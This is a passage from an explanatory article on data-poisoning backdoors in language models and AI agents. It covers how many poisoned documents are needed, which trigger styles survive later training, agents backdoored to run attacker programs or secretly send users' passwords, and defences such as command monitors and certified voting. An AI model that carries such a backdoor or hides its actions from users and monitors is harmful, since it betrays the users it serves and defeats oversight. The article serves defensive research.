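Broader training can also disable a backdoor. When Souly and colleagues put all of Llama's poisoned examples at the start of fine-tuning, the clean examples that followed eventually cut the backdoor's success rate to almost zero. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), poisoning 90 (2 per cent) of the 4,500 examples that taught a model to refuse harmful requests created a backdoor that worked more than 90 per cent of the time. Preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, then deactivated it.

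Other backdoors survive all these stages. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) built AI agents that run commands on a user's computer. They trained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens, 0.1 per cent of which were poisoned to make the models download and run an attacker's program when the trigger appeared. They then put the models through clean fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. The table gives the share of prompts for which at least one of 32 attempts produced the malicious command.

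| Parameters | Trigger is an ordinary file path containing "anthropic" | Trigger is a rare string of symbols |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The largest model produced the command in 50.9 per cent of single attempts with the file-path trigger. Tests of ordinary ability did not reveal the backdoor.

These results came from documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose, such as a note about a software update. When the poisoned documents instead showed conversations in which an assistant ran the command, the rate fell from 92.7 to 3.2 per cent. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean conversations can overwrite a pattern of response but don't correct a false belief about what a situation requires.

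### More harmful behaviour

Gibberish is also an unusually simple behaviour to plant. Anthropic acknowledges that the result may not extend to more harmful behaviour or to larger models, and the 2026 experiments suggest that harmful behaviour requires more poisoned documents. Hu and colleagues' poisoning rate of 0.1 per cent amounted to about 500,000 documents. When they used only 250, none of the finished agents from five training runs ever ran the malicious command. With 2,500 documents, one 4-billion-parameter model produced the command for 1.4 per cent of prompts, and three smaller models did so for at most 0.1 per cent.

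Their documents were about 200 tokens each, so 250 of them held only an eighth as much text as the 250 in the gibberish experiment. But 2,500 of them held slightly more text than those 250, and the attack still almost never worked. The comparison can't separate the effect of the harder behaviour from that of the later training.

These runs also do not show whether such behaviour depends on the number of poisoned documents or their share of the training data. With the rare trigger, 50,000 poisoned documents gave a success rate of 20.8 per cent in a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 40 billion tokens, but 0.8 per cent in a 4-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion. Each figure comes from a single run, and results varied widely between runs. At 0.1 per cent poisoning, three otherwise identical runs of the larger model had success rates ranging from 3.8 to 20 per cent.

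The evidence from fine-tuning is clearer. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained agents to send a user's passwords and keys to an attacker once the computer's date reached 2026, without mentioning it in their replies. Across 161 runs, they varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached a 90 per cent success rate, even when almost half the data was poisoned. Runs commonly reached that rate with about 1,000 poisoned examples. This supports measuring poisoning by the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data, although the amount of clean data varied only fourfold. The threshold was about ten times the number of examples that GPT-3.5 Turbo needed to learn the language switch, but the models and training settings also differed.

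Clean examples helped keep this backdoor hidden. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of the 36 successful backdoors fired on no more than 2 per cent of ordinary requests, compared with 7 of 27 when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones.

The objection about scale is harder to answer. The gibberish experiment only tested models with up to 13 billion parameters, trained on up to 260 billion tokens, and the agents in Hu and colleagues' study were smaller still. In that study, the attack succeeded more often on larger models given the same poisoned data, so there is no reason to expect even larger models to be safer.

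### Filters and monitors

A filter would have to find nearly all the poisoned documents, since a few hundred may be enough to alter a model. The random tokens in the gibberish experiment would be fairly easy to spot, but a false statement in a software note would not. Anthropic nevertheless argues that poisoning somewhat favours the defender, because the attacker has to choose the documents first and the developer can then inspect both the data and the trained model.

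A developer can also check each of an agent's actions before it runs. Pallakonda and colleagues built a monitor in which a small, fast model screens every command and a larger model reviews the suspicious ones. In a test, it caught every malicious command and wrongly flagged 1.73 per cent of legitimate ones. But the malicious commands were all the same, so the test doesn't show how well the monitor would catch others.

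Limiting what an agent may do reduces the damage a backdoor can cause, whether or not anyone finds it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) notes that an agent without permission to change protected files can't delete them on its own. Matsuoka found no public record up to August 2026 of a dormant instruction leading to coordinated destruction by AI agents.

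### Why certificates do not yet cover pretraining

None of these defences comes with a proof that an attack within a given budget must fail. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) lists certificates for linear models, methods that work with any model, and guarantees from differential privacy in limited settings. All three have problems at the scale of pretraining.

A vote among models trained on separate parts of the data can withstand 250 inserted documents only if the winner leads by about 500 votes, which requires at least 500 models. Dividing 260 billion tokens among 500 models gives each about 520 million, enough for 26 million parameters at 20 tokens per parameter. Each model would be one five-hundredth the size of the original and would write much worse text, and a user would have to run all 500. A larger dataset would allow more parts of the same size, and so a guarantee against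 more inserted documents, but the developer could not then use the extra data to train better models.

Differential privacy can guarantee that 250 altered documents multiply the chance of a bad outcome by no more than about 2.7, but only if ε is at most 0.004. Even at ε = 0.01, which is a weaker guarantee, the private trees described earlier were often little better than guessing.

Methods that analyse a single training run must track every set of weights that the poison could produce. The exact method for linear models took up to an hour to find the worst five label flips among 100 points. Pythia's pretraining, by comparison, adjusted 6.9 billion parameters over 143,000 steps.

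Text creates a further difficulty because a model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on those before it. A certificate for the tenth token therefore fails if an attacker can change the third. Requiring every token to stay the same is also stricter than necessary, because many changes of wording are harmless. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) addresses these problems for later training.

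Ghitu and Wicker therefore also certify that an attacker can't produce a particular harmful word or phrase. Suppose 50 models vote on the next word, with 20 votes for "add", 18 for "mix", 12 for "stir" and none for "ignite". Altering two training examples could make "mix" win. Making "ignite" win would take at least 14, because it has to overtake all three other words.

In experiments, voting cut the success rate of backdoor attacks from 40–48 per cent to below 6 per cent. But generating text is slow because many models have to vote on each token. The certificates also cover only the data used after pretraining. If the voting models all start from one pretrained model that already contains a backdoor, the trigger could change all their votes at once.
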